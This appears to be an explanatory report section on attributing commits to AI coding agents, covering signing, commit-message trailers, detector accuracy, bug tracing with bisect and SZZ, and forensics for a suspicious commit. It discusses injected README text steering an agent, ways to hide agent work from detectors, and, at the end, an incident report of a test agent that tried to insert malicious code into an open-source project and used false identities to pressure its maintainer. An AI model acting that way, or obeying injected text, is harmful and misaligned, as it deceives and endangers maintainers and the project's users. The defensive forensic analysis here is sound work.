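A team can also sign its commits. Git's signature covers the files, the parent commit, the author and the message, including its trailers. If someone deletes `Co-authored-by: Claude` from a signed commit, the signature no longer matches. If a developer and her agent can both use the same key, the signature can't show which of them signed.

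An agent with its own signing key would be easier to identify. This works best for a cloud agent that has no access to anyone's personal key. On Ada's laptop, an agent that can reach both its own key and Ada's could sign as itself or as Ada.

A signature doesn't survive a rebase or a squash, since both create new commits that need new signatures. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a different kind of signature to avoid this problem. The document is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and the IETF hasn't adopted or endorsed it. The August version expires in February 2027.

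Morrison also objects that GitHub and GitLab each keep their own directory of signing keys. His proposal publishes the keys through DNS, the system that computers use to look up domain names. It then divides contributors into three groups, each with its own trailer:

| Trailer | Contributor | Can it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| `Acted-By` | A person or an organisation | Yes, with its own key |
| `Executed-By` | A bot working on someone's behalf | Yes, within limits that the person or organisation sets |
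| `Drafted-With` | An AI model or a tool | No |

A program that checks the trailers must reject a model's name in the `Acted-By` line. An earlier version of Morrison's draft also calls for such programs to display one of three results: "verified" for a valid signature, "claimed" for a name without a publicly verifiable signature, and "anonymous" for no name. GitHub could use something like this for co-author trailers, which look the same whether or not they are true.

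The signature has serious weaknesses. It covers only the tree hash, which git computes from all the files in a commit. This hash stays the same through a rebase only if the files do, contrary to Morrison's argument that a rebase preserves it. People usually rebase because the main branch has changed. If a colleague has edited the README there, Ada's rebased commit contains the new README, so its tree hash is different and her signature fails. A squash merge has the same problem if the main branch contains changes that her branch doesn't.

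The signature also doesn't cover the trailers, so someone could delete the `Drafted-With` line and Ada's signature would still be valid. An ordinary commit signature is better in this respect for a company that wants to know which changes came from an agent, because it covers the trailers.

Old signatures can also be reused. Suppose Ada signs a commit with a security hole, and a colleague fixes it in the next one. An attacker with write access could restore the old files exactly and copy Ada's trailers into the new commit. The tree hash would be the same as before, so a checking program would report Ada as the verified author of a commit she never made. Morrison accepts that the signature can't distinguish two commits with identical files, but thinks the attribution should carry over in such cases. That seems right for a harmless rebase, but here it would blame Ada for the attacker's commit.

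An optional trailer is supposed to tie the signature to one commit through a public log, but Morrison leaves the log's design to a future document. It's also unclear how the trailer could contain its own commit's identifier, because git computes that identifier from the message that includes the trailer.

### How the methods compare

For now, a company in Ada's position can get most of the benefit from separate agent accounts, a session identifier in every commit message, and a merge setting that keeps trailers. Line records are worth adding if developers often edit the agent's code before they commit it.

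| Method | Smallest unit | Resistance to forgery | After a rebase | After a squash merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account | Commit | Weak in git, where anyone can type a name; better if the agent has its own credentials and the hosting service logs its pushes | Author name stays | The new commit may have another author |
| `Co-authored-by` and `Assisted-by` | Commit | None; plain text | Stays with the message | Stays if the new message includes it |
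| `Agent-Logs-Url` | Commit | Weak alone; a reviewer can check the link against GitHub's logs | Stays with the message | Stays if the new message includes it |
| Agent Trace | Line | No signature in the format | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool |
| Git AI | Line | Weak; people can edit notes | Moves automatically, according to its developers | The same on a laptop; a merge on GitHub's servers needs another program |
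| Kainan and Hershman's statement | Commit, with its sessions | Strong, if the agent can't reach the key or the collector | Needs a new statement | Needs a new statement |
| Commit signature | Commit | Strong, if the agent can't reach the key | Needs a new signature | Needs a new signature |
| Morrison's draft | Commit | Strong for the files, none for the AI label; others can reuse an old signature | Valid only if all files are identical | Valid only if all files are identical |

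## Can unlabelled agent commits be recognised from their content?

Agents made every commit in Lu and colleagues' project, but only 28.4% of the commits named one. If a commit has no label, Ada's company can still examine its message, its size and its code. Researchers have built detectors that do this, and their results range from nearly perfect to quite poor, largely because they answer different questions:

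- An agent wrote this pull request. Which agent was it?
- Did an agent or a person write this pull request?
- Which of these commits did agents write, when people wrote most of them?

Ada's company needs to answer the question about commits, which is also the hardest.

### Naming the agent

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used 33,580 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. He described each with 41 features, such as the length of the commit messages and the number of links in the description. XGBoost then named the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high.)

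That score is weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. The model almost never missed a Codex pull request but recognised only 57% of Claude Code's. If each agent counted equally, the average would be about 89%.

The test contained no human work, so the model's only options were the five agents. It would also attribute a pull request that Ada wrote herself to one of them.

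Some of the accuracy may also have come from labels. The most useful feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and a trailer adds lines. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, later removed trailers and similar marks from the same pull requests, and the share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. He also reversed his earlier conclusion that Codex writes unusually detailed messages, after finding that they were unusually short.

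### Telling agents from people in pull requests

AgenTag uses four inputs: the title and description, the commit messages, the added code, and the 41 features. Before the main tests, Ghaleb removed trailers, links to the agents' websites, standard text that vendors insert, and the agents' names. Without these marks, the text-only model still identified the right agent with an F1 of 0.947, down from 0.973, but its score for Claude Code fell from 0.717 to 0.446.

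A further test added 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labels as human. With equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, AgenTag distinguished them with an F1 of 0.89. Using only the title and description gave 0.85, or 0.81 in repositories left out of the training data. Using only the code gave 0.65.

Ghaleb found an explicit agent identifier, such as a "Generated with" line, in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. The true share of mislabelled pull requests is probably higher, because an agent may leave no identifier.

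He also used these identifiers to check the detector, whose input excluded them. It rated 87 of the "human" pull requests as more than 90% likely to be an agent's, and 39% of those contained an identifier. This is good evidence that the detector picks up real features of agents' writing.

The detector's F1 of 0.89 was measured on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, and it would be lower in a repository where agents are rare. Suppose agents wrote 59 of 1,000 pull requests and the detector misclassifies 11% of each group. It would correctly flag about 53 pull requests as agent-written and wrongly flag about 104, so only about a third of its flags would be right.

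### Finding agent commits at their real frequency

Horikawa and colleagues tested this directly, using commits instead of pull requests. They collected 7,837,946 commits made to 1,226 established repositories before and after coding agents became common. The main test used 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which 5.9% carried the signature of one of five agents. They masked the signatures and tested each detector only on repositories excluded from its training data.

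One of their measures is ROC AUC, the ranking score that Zavrak called AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The table also includes TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it appears in a commit and how rare it is in other commits.

| Detector and input | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
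| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

At the best precision, 0.332, about 33 of every 100 flagged commits were by agents and the other 67 carried no known agent signature. A random 100 commits would include about six by agents, so the detector's precision is about 5.6 times what chance would give, but still far too low to support an accusation against a developer.

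Precision is low despite the good AUC because agent commits are rare in the test, which contains about 32 human commits for every two agent commits. The detector flags one of the two agent commits and two of the 32 human ones, so one flag in three is right.

Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help much. Of the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, and these made up only 5.3% of all agent commits. Given 16 labelled examples, the large language model gpt-6-sol ranked a sample of 4,000 commits about as well as XGBoost did, with an AUC of 0.802 compared with 0.783, a difference that could be chance.

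Some of the 67 may be unsigned agent work. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as human if it has no recognised AI signature and doesn't come from a known bot. They left Codex out of the study because their rules can't identify its commits, so some of those commits are probably in the human group.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found only 843 commits with Codex's name, although a public dataset lists 814,522 pull requests by Codex. They attribute the gap to squash merges. Many Codex commits could therefore lack its name, so the detector's true precision could be higher than 33%, by an unknown amount.

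The test may also make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers removed the signatures but left the rest of the messages mostly unchanged. A developer who wants to hide an agent's work may rewrite the whole message.

### How the share of agent commits changes precision

The 5.9% is an average over 15 months in which agent use grew quickly. In August 2026, Claude Code and Copilot together made about 11% of the commits in one of Horikawa and colleagues' tests. Khosravani and Mockus found a similar rise in projects with at least one labelled agent commit, where the labelled share grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

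The share also depends on where researchers look for labels. Khosravani and Mockus searched an earlier snapshot for Claude Code's own account and found only 3.3% of the commits they found when they also searched commit messages.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median share of recognisably AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in projects created after August 2025 and about 10% in older ones. These medians seem to leave out projects with no such commits.

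If the TF-IDF detector kept finding 49.7% of agent commits and wrongly flagging 6.3% of human ones, its precision would vary like this:

| Share of commits by agents | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5.9% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 77% |

Even in a project where agents make 30% of the commits, almost a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

### What the detectors measure

The detectors rely mostly on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages. Horikawa and colleagues built a detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed. It reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with 32 features.

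They then compared agent commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. So if a developer writes a 70-word message for a large change, these detectors can hardly distinguish that commit from one by Claude Code.

She could also remove most of the signal by telling her agent to write short messages. Ghaleb suggests that an instruction in a project file such as `CLAUDE.md` might lower a detector's accuracy, but he didn't test this.

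Human messages are getting longer too. A detector trained against human commits from 2023 and 2024 reached an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.792 for one trained against recent human commits. Either people now write more like agents, or agents wrote more of the recent commits attributed to people.

The code is a weaker clue than the message. Among commits of similar size, TF-IDF scored only 0.533 for Claude Code when given only the code change. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested code-only detectors on about two million samples from people and 77 models, and found performance "far below practical usability", particularly for unfamiliar kinds of code and for code that a person and a model had produced together. Ada's commits are often of this last kind because she edits what her agent writes.

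### New agents and later months

A detector also has to recognise agents that didn't exist when somebody trained it. To imitate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of the training data:

| Agent left out | XGBoost AUC | TF-IDF AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |

TF-IDF was the best detector in the main test, but it had mostly learned the vocabulary of particular agents. XGBoost kept more of its ranking ability because it relies on length and size. But it flagged only about 700 of Claude Code's 141,034 commits (0.5%) when its threshold was chosen on the other agents. It did better on Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, with AUCs of at least 0.89, but those tests were much smaller, with only 75 agent commits for Devin.

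Detectors of ordinary AI-written text have a similar problem. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector that had a high AUC but, at a usable threshold, labelled most human text from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated.

Performance can also change from month to month without any change to the detector. A model trained on commits from June 2025 ranked Copilot's commits with an AUC of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. Horikawa and colleagues suggest a change in Copilot's message templates as one explanation. The share of its messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, then recovered.

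The same model, at its original threshold, found at most 9.1% of Claude Code commits in any later month. Yet its precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0% as Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. A company that tracked only precision would wrongly think its detector was getting better. Retraining raised TF-IDF's AUC for Claude Code in August 2026 from 0.631 to 0.801, but didn't clearly help with Copilot.

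### What a score can be used for

Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that the maintainer of an open-source media player closed as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits carried no agent signature. The contributor said that AI had helped only with autocompletion, but more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. A detector couldn't have settled the dispute, because large changes tend to score highly whoever makes them.

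A detector's score is useful for deciding which commits to check first. If an unlabelled commit scores highly, Ada's company can search its harness records for a matching session. If there isn't one, somebody can ask the developer, who may have used a personal account or just written a long commit message. A low score doesn't prove that a person wrote the commit, since the best detector missed half of the agent commits.

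Researchers can use scores to find doubtful labels in their data, as Ghaleb did with the "human" pull requests. They can also estimate how much code AI writes overall. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions US developers contributed in December 2024.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.964, far above the commit detectors. But its AI examples were complete functions that a model had written from a description. These are probably easier to recognise than commits that mix human and AI code.

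An estimate of the overall share can be useful even if many individual judgements are wrong, provided that the error rates are known. If q is the share of commits a detector flags, R its recall and F the share of human commits it wrongly flags, then the share written by agents is:

a = (q − F) / (R − F)

The TF-IDF detector flagged about 8.9% of all commits. Correcting for its recall (49.7%) and false-positive rate (6.3%) puts the agent share at about 6%, which matches the labelled share.

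But the result is very sensitive to F. Suppose people started writing longer messages, and F rose to 8% without anyone noticing. The detector would then flag about 10.5% of commits, and using the old F in the formula would give an agent share of almost 10%, although the true share was still 5.9%.

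## How is a faulty commit traced to its cause?

A company may know that an agent wrote a commit and still not know why the code in it is wrong. To find out, an investigator has to do five things in order:

1. Reproduce the fault with a test.
2. Find the commit that introduced it.
3. Find the session behind the commit.
4. Find the step in the session at which the faulty code appeared.
5. Find what led to that step.

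This invented case involves no attacker. On 8 April, Ada asks her agent to limit each client to 100 requests a minute and to check the company's guidelines first. The agent writes `rate_limit.py`, which counts requests by IP address, and Ada commits it as A. She then renames a variable by hand and commits that change as B. A colleague approves the pull request, and GitHub squashes A and B into a single commit, S. On 11 May, a customer moves two of its shops onto one internet connection. The shops now share an IP address and therefore a single limit, so the service starts rejecting their orders.

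### Searching the history with a test

The investigator writes a small program that imitates the two shops. It sends 60 requests from each within a minute, using different API keys (codes that identify the sender) but the same address. If the service rejects any of the 120, the fault is present.

The `git bisect` command can then find the first commit with the fault. The investigator names a version that fails the test and an older one that passes. Git tries a commit halfway between them, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats:

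```bash
git bisect start
git bisect bad main
git bisect good v2.3
git bisect run python /tmp/two_shops.py
```

If there are 500 commits between the two versions, this takes about nine tests.

The date of the first complaint is a poor guide to where to start the search, because the version from 10 May already had the fault, though no customer had triggered it. The investigator therefore goes back to version 2.3, from March, and confirms that it passes. Running bisect from there identifies S as the first faulty commit.

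An unreliable test can ruin the search, because one wrong result makes git discard the half that contains the faulty commit. If a test gives the wrong result 5% of the time, a search that runs it nine times has a 37% chance of at least one wrong result. This is a risk with a rate limiter because its behaviour depends on timing.

S contains both Ada's work and the agent's, so the investigator gets A and B from the pull request, tests them separately and finds that A already fails.

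### Blame and the SZZ algorithm

`git blame` gives a different answer. On the main branch it names S for the faulty line. On Ada's original branch it names B, because of her renaming:

```diff
-client = request.ip
+client_id = request.ip
```

Ada was the last person to change this line, but the agent had already chosen the IP address in commit A, so a text search works better here. `git log -S "request.ip"` lists the commits that added or removed that text, and on Ada's branch it finds commit A.

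The SZZ algorithm automates the use of blame. Its name comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It starts from a commit that fixed a fault, takes the lines that the fix deleted or changed, and finds the commits that last changed those lines. Unlike bisect, it doesn't need a test, so researchers can run it on thousands of projects. But it needs a fix, and it makes several known errors:

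- If the fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, SZZ has nothing to trace.
- If the fix also tidies up unrelated code, SZZ blames whoever wrote that code.
- If someone reformatted or renamed the faulty line, SZZ blames them, as it would blame Ada on her branch.
- If the fault came from a change elsewhere, SZZ looks in the wrong place. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update the code that calls it. The fix changes the call, whose history doesn't include the renaming.

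The commit that introduced a bug fairly often has no files in common with the fix. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the Linux kernel in which this was true of over 13% of bug-introducing commits.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, measured the errors on 200 Linux fixes for which developers had named the faulty commit:

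| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LLM4SZZ, the best earlier method | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

About half of the commits that the original SZZ identified had not introduced the bug. SZZ-Agent, the researchers' own method, first has Claude Code judge the commits that SZZ finds. If none of them fits, it searches the history much as bisect does, except that the model reads each version of the code to check for the bug. A simpler version did better, with an F1 of 0.81. It gives the agent all the commits that touched the repaired files, and the agent searches them for short pieces of text from the fix, much like the search for `request.ip`.

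Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a whole repository and a fix, with no instructions on how to search for the faulty commit. In about 80% of runs, it read through the list of commits before opening any individual change. It reached an F1 of 0.771 on 79 Java fixes, compared with 0.696 for Risse and Böhme's simpler version. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key, and its F1 rose to 0.938 after the researchers corrected the key. The corrections came from an analysis of Claude Code's failures, so the higher score may slightly overstate its accuracy.

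These tools are good enough to suggest where to look first, but an investigator should still run the test on the suggested commit and its parent.

### Faults in agent-written code

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's contained a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible in size.

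This is weak evidence that agents introduce no more faults than people. The researchers identified fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail" in commit messages, then used a standard version of SZZ. If SZZ is wrong about as often for both groups, its errors would tend to hide a real difference. The data also end in November 2025, so faults that take months to appear, like the one in Ada's rate limiter, would often be missing.

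Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser method on a much larger collection. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit 0.33 times as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. The figure was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents.

The study compared this shortcut with ordinary SZZ on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two methods agreed on whether the fault came from an agent or a human in 99% of cases. However, ordinary SZZ attributed the fault to an agent in only 1.1% of cases, so a method that always returned "human" would have agreed with it almost as often. The study also leaves out faults that an agent fixed, and counts unlabelled agent commits as human.

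Reverts avoid some of these problems, because a revert normally names the commit it undoes. Reverts undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. OpenHands had a higher revert rate than humans, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. But teams fix many faults with a new commit instead of a revert, so reverts show only some of them.

Another way to avoid SZZ is to run an automatic code checker before and after every commit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) did this for 302,600 AI-written commits and found that 22.7% of the problems they introduced were still in the latest version of the code. This method links each problem to a commit quite reliably, but only if the checker can recognise the problem. A checker would probably miss Ada's fault, because `request.ip` is valid code.

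None of these studies measured how often SZZ identifies the wrong commit when an agent wrote the code. The error rates above come from datasets that were not selected for agent-written code.

### From the commit to the session and the step

In the invented case, a hook added a session identifier to the message of commit A. The squash merge dropped the identifier from the main branch, but it is still in the pull request. The investigator opens the session log and searches for the first edit that contains `request.ip`, which is event 14. The agent read the guidelines at event 4.

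A long session is easier to search if a program first sorts the events by type. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes a program that shows searching, reading, editing and running commands in different colours on a timeline. The researchers had an agent attempt two real GitHub issues ten times each. On one issue, two runs took a similar approach to the repair, but one kept testing its edits and the other never did. The researchers didn't check whether either repair worked, so the timeline shows where a test was missing but not whether that caused a fault.

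If a sub-agent made the edit, the investigator also has to find out who gave it the task. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out how to do this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and edit files. They read its source code, had it perform a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They sorted what they found into five classes:

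| Class | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text or summaries in the session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | Model, permissions, personality files |
| Knowledge | Memory files, user profile, search index |
| Communication | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, list of sub-agent runs |

To reconstruct a delegation, an investigator first looks in the parent agent's transcript for a `sessions_spawn` call, which contains the task and the child session's identifier. The investigator then uses the identifier to find the child's transcript, where the instructions are labeled `user` although the parent agent wrote them. OpenClaw's session index may also record the parent in a `spawnedBy` field.

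OpenClaw also keeps a separate list of sub-agent runs, with each run's task and its start and end times. By default, it removes each entry an hour after creating it, and some settings remove the entry as soon as the sub-agent finishes. The list seems meant for tracking current work, not for later investigations. The sub-agent's transcript often survives, and if someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames its transcript file.

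OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours the next time it starts logging. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody altered the transcript. After a month, an investigator could still reconstruct the delegation but probably couldn't compare the transcript with the logs.

Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request can leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. The absence of a scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

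### Which record decides

The investigator in Ada's case now knows which step produced the faulty line. Five explanations are still possible, and different records decide between them:

| Possible cause | Deciding record | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The issue and Ada's prompt as they stood on 8 April | Both say "each client", and the prompt refers to the guidelines |
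| Stale context | The text the agent received at event 4, and the guidelines' version history | The agent received the March version, which says to identify clients by address; since 2 April, the guidelines have required the API key |
| Model error | The request, the text at event 4 and the edit at event 14 | The agent did what the text told it to do |
| Bad human edit | The agent's edit, commit A and commit B | The agent wrote `request.ip`, and Ada only renamed a variable |
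| Missed review | The pull request's approvals, comments and tests | A colleague approved it after four minutes without comment, and no test used two clients at one address |

The evidence points to stale context. Ada's laptop held an old copy of the guidelines, and the agent followed it. The reviewer then missed the mistake.

Many agent-written changes may get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of one. Someone may have read the code without leaving a record, but an investigator can't assume that.

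Model error would have been the hardest of the five to explain. If the agent had received the current guidelines and ignored them, the company could show that the model went wrong, but probably not why. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a similar limit in a hypothetical case where a financial assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm using the assistant can check prompts, documents and tool calls, but only the model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour.

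### When several causes are jointly responsible

A common way to test a possible cause is to ask whether the fault would have happened without it. In Ada's case, at least three causes pass this test. The orders would not have failed if the agent had read the current guidelines, if the reviewer had noticed the address, or if the customer had kept separate connections. The customer's connection setup isn't in git, so neither bisect nor SZZ could find that cause.

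The test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the issue, like the old guidelines, had contained an instruction to count requests by internet address. Correcting only one of them might not have prevented the fault, so neither would seem to matter. The investigator has to consider what would have happened with both corrected.

The author of the last changed line may not be the source of the fault. Running `git blame` on Ada's branch leads to Ada, who changed a name, and searching for `request.ip` leads to the agent, which followed its instructions. But the mistake began with an old file on a laptop, and no commit in the repository records that file. If the company only told Ada to be more careful, the next agent to read an old copy could make the same mistake.

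### The same case with one record missing

Now suppose the company's log, like Coder's, doesn't keep the results of tool calls. The investigator can see that the agent opened the guidelines at event 4 but not what it received. Ada's laptop has since replaced the old copy with the current one.

Two explanations now fit every remaining record. Either the agent read the old guidelines and followed them (stale context), or it read the current ones and ignored them (a model error). The company can still rule out a bad human edit and show that the review was quick, but it can't tell which explanation is right. If the context was stale, the company should make sure that agents fetch the latest guidelines. If the model made an error, the company might add an automatic check of how the code identifies clients.

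Reruns could help show which explanation is more likely. Suppose the agent chose the internet address in 16 of 20 runs with the old guidelines and in 4 of 20 with the current ones. If both versions of the guidelines were equally likely to have been on the laptop, stale context would be about four times as likely as a model error. That might be enough to decide which remedy to try first.

The company's file store still has both versions of the guidelines, so a stored hash of the result, like those WorkOS keeps, would have settled the question.

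### When the fault is in the agent's own program

Cursor might also have found the current guidelines on the laptop but given the model an old copy from its own temporary storage. The session log would show that the model received the old text, but not which part of the program supplied it.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) addresses a similar gap between an agent's log and the code that ran. Agent applications log steps such as planning or opening a web page, but often omit the function calls that carried out those steps. The goal is to find the call that first brought malicious content into the application. The paper traces faults in the application's own code, not in code that an agent wrote.

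In one example, a research assistant called GPT-Researcher produced a report with false information. The log pointed to a poisoned document in the assistant's knowledge base. But the program contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside text. An analyst could have used the log to rule out only 377 of them and would have had to inspect the other 1,518 by hand.

The tool Origin first traces how data from each call moves through the program. With some help from the application's developers, it then groups the program's functions by the kind of source they use, such as stored knowledge or the web. An analyst can ask which stored knowledge reaches the model's prompt, and Origin shows only the relevant paths.

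Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents in five applications, and it found the right call in all eight. It narrowed the search to between 6% and 36% of the data-flow graph. They also gave three existing analysis tools the correct start and end points, but the tools failed to confirm the connection between those points in 23 of 24 attempts.

The perfect score probably overstates how well Origin would do elsewhere. The researchers did the investigations themselves, and they added one of Origin's rules after these same case studies showed it was missing. Origin also puts a fair number of functions in the wrong group. Its precision ranges from 0.70 to 0.88 across applications.

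Origin wouldn't help Ada's company much, because Origin needs the application's source code, which Cursor doesn't publish. Cai and colleagues also exclude agents whose model chooses each next step, because reading the code can't show which tool the model will call.

The company could still find out whether Cursor supplied the old text. A hook could record a hash of the guidelines file on the laptop when the agent opens it, and a gateway could record a hash of the text that reaches the model, after removing any line numbers Cursor adds. If the hashes differ, the text changed between the file and the gateway, and the company can send both records to Cursor's developers.

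## How can investigators tell who or what was behind a malicious commit?

The rate limiter that counted customers by internet address was a mistake, and nobody gained from it. The exception in the earlier example is more suspicious, because it lets any request with a certain header skip the limit. The commit that added it carries Ada's name, but she doesn't remember asking for it. There are six possible explanations:

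1. Ada wrote the exception by hand.
2. Ada told her agent to write it.
3. Text that the agent read, such as the poisoned README, steered it.
4. Someone used Ada's stolen credentials.
5. The agent added the exception although nothing had told it to.
6. Someone else made the commit and typed Ada's name into the author field.

Several of these can be true at once. A thief with Ada's credentials can have an agent make the commit. Ada could also have planted the instruction in a file herself and let her agent find it, so that the commit looks like the result of an attack. An investigator therefore has to establish separately who or what wrote the code, whose account delivered it and who wanted the result.

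### Evidence for and against each explanation

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada wrote it by hand | Operating-system records show her editor saving the file while no agent was running | A session log contains the same edit, and an independent record confirms it |
| Ada told an agent to write it | Her own prompt asks for the exception, and she approved the edit after seeing it | The complete prompts and rule files contain no such request |
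| Injected text steered the agent | The text the agent received before the edit contains the instruction, and Ada's prompts don't | The log holds everything the agent read, and none of it asks for the exception |
| Someone used stolen credentials | Login and token records show a push from an unfamiliar machine | The laptop's process tree shows that the push started there, in a session Ada opened |
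| The agent acted without instructions | The session contains the edit, and nothing in the complete input asks for it | An instruction turns up in a prompt, a rule file or a retrieved page |
| Someone forged the author name | GitHub's push record names another account, and the commit lacks Ada's usual signature | Ada's account pushed the commit, or her key signed it |

Much of the evidence about who made a commit is weaker than it looks. A valid signature from a developer's key rules out a stranger who only typed the developer's name, but not a thief who has the key or an agent on the developer's laptop. A missing signature on the main branch means little after a squash merge, which replaces the original commits with a new one, so the investigator should check the original commits in the pull request.

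A push from an account other than the author's doesn't prove forgery either. Colleagues who share a branch often push one another's commits, which leaves the author names unchanged. The investigator can ask the person who pushed the commit.

Login records can mislead investigators. Ada may have logged in from an unfamiliar address because she was working at a hotel, or a thief may have used her usual address by controlling her laptop remotely. Token records are often more precise. If the push used a token that Ada had created for a build server, theft from that server becomes much more likely.

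An approval shows only that a person or a setting let the action through. If Ada clicked "allow", she may have been approving her own request, an injected instruction she overlooked, or something the agent came up with. Knowing what Cursor showed her at that moment helps investigators tell which.

The hardest explanation to prove is that the agent acted without instructions, because the investigator has to check every prompt, rule file and tool result and find no instruction behind the commit. A log without tool results, such as Coder's, can't support that conclusion.

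### Commits that look identical in git

Git alone can't distinguish between most of these explanations. A commit's timestamps don't help much, because they come from the settings of the machine that created it, and anyone can change them.

| Two explanations with the same commit | Record that can separate them |
|---|---|
| Ada typed the code, or her local agent wrote it and added no trailer | Session log, hooks or gateway traffic |
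| Ada asked for the exception, or injected text did | The complete prompts and the text the agent received |
| Injected text asked for it, or nothing did | The text the agent received |
| Ada pushed it, or a thief with her credentials and signing key did | Login and token records, and the laptop's process tree |
| Ada made an unsigned commit, or someone forged her name on one | GitHub's push record |

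An administrator can check a push record in minutes, if the company still has it. The second and third pairs are harder because many companies never store what the agent read.

Some of this evidence also disappears quickly, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. The full text that a harness assembles for the model may exist only while the session is open. In Ada's case, the investigator should try to copy that text before Ada closes Cursor, then save the local transcript, and then collect GitHub's logs, which Ada can't edit.

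### Why a missing session log doesn't prove that a person wrote the code

If the company finds no session for the commit, an agent may still have written the exception. Ada may have used a personal account that the company's hooks don't cover, the hook script may have crashed, or the harness may have deleted an old transcript.

How strongly a missing session log suggests that a human wrote a commit depends on what share of agent sessions the company logs and what share of the code agents write. Suppose the company logs 80% of agent sessions, and agents write 50 of a team's 100 commits. Then 10 agent commits and all 50 human commits have no log, so agents wrote 10 of the 60 commits without a log, or about 17%.

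If agents write 90 of 100 commits and 18 of those have no log, the unlogged commits are those 18 and the ten by humans. Agents therefore wrote about 64% of the unlogged commits, so a missing log would more likely mean a gap in the logging than a human author.

Even these figures could overstate the chance that a human wrote a malicious commit. They are based on the assumption that logging misses sessions at random, but an attacker has a reason to use an agent the company doesn't log. Content-based detectors can't reliably identify these unlogged commits, because most of their flags are wrong where agent commits are rare.

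The company needs positive evidence to show that Ada wrote the code, such as records that her editor saved the file repeatedly over ten minutes while no agent process ran and no traffic went to a model provider. Even with those records, she could have copied the code from a chatbot on her phone.

### The test agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code

In July 2026, an agent acted harmfully towards an open-source project without anyone telling it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where the agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

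According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

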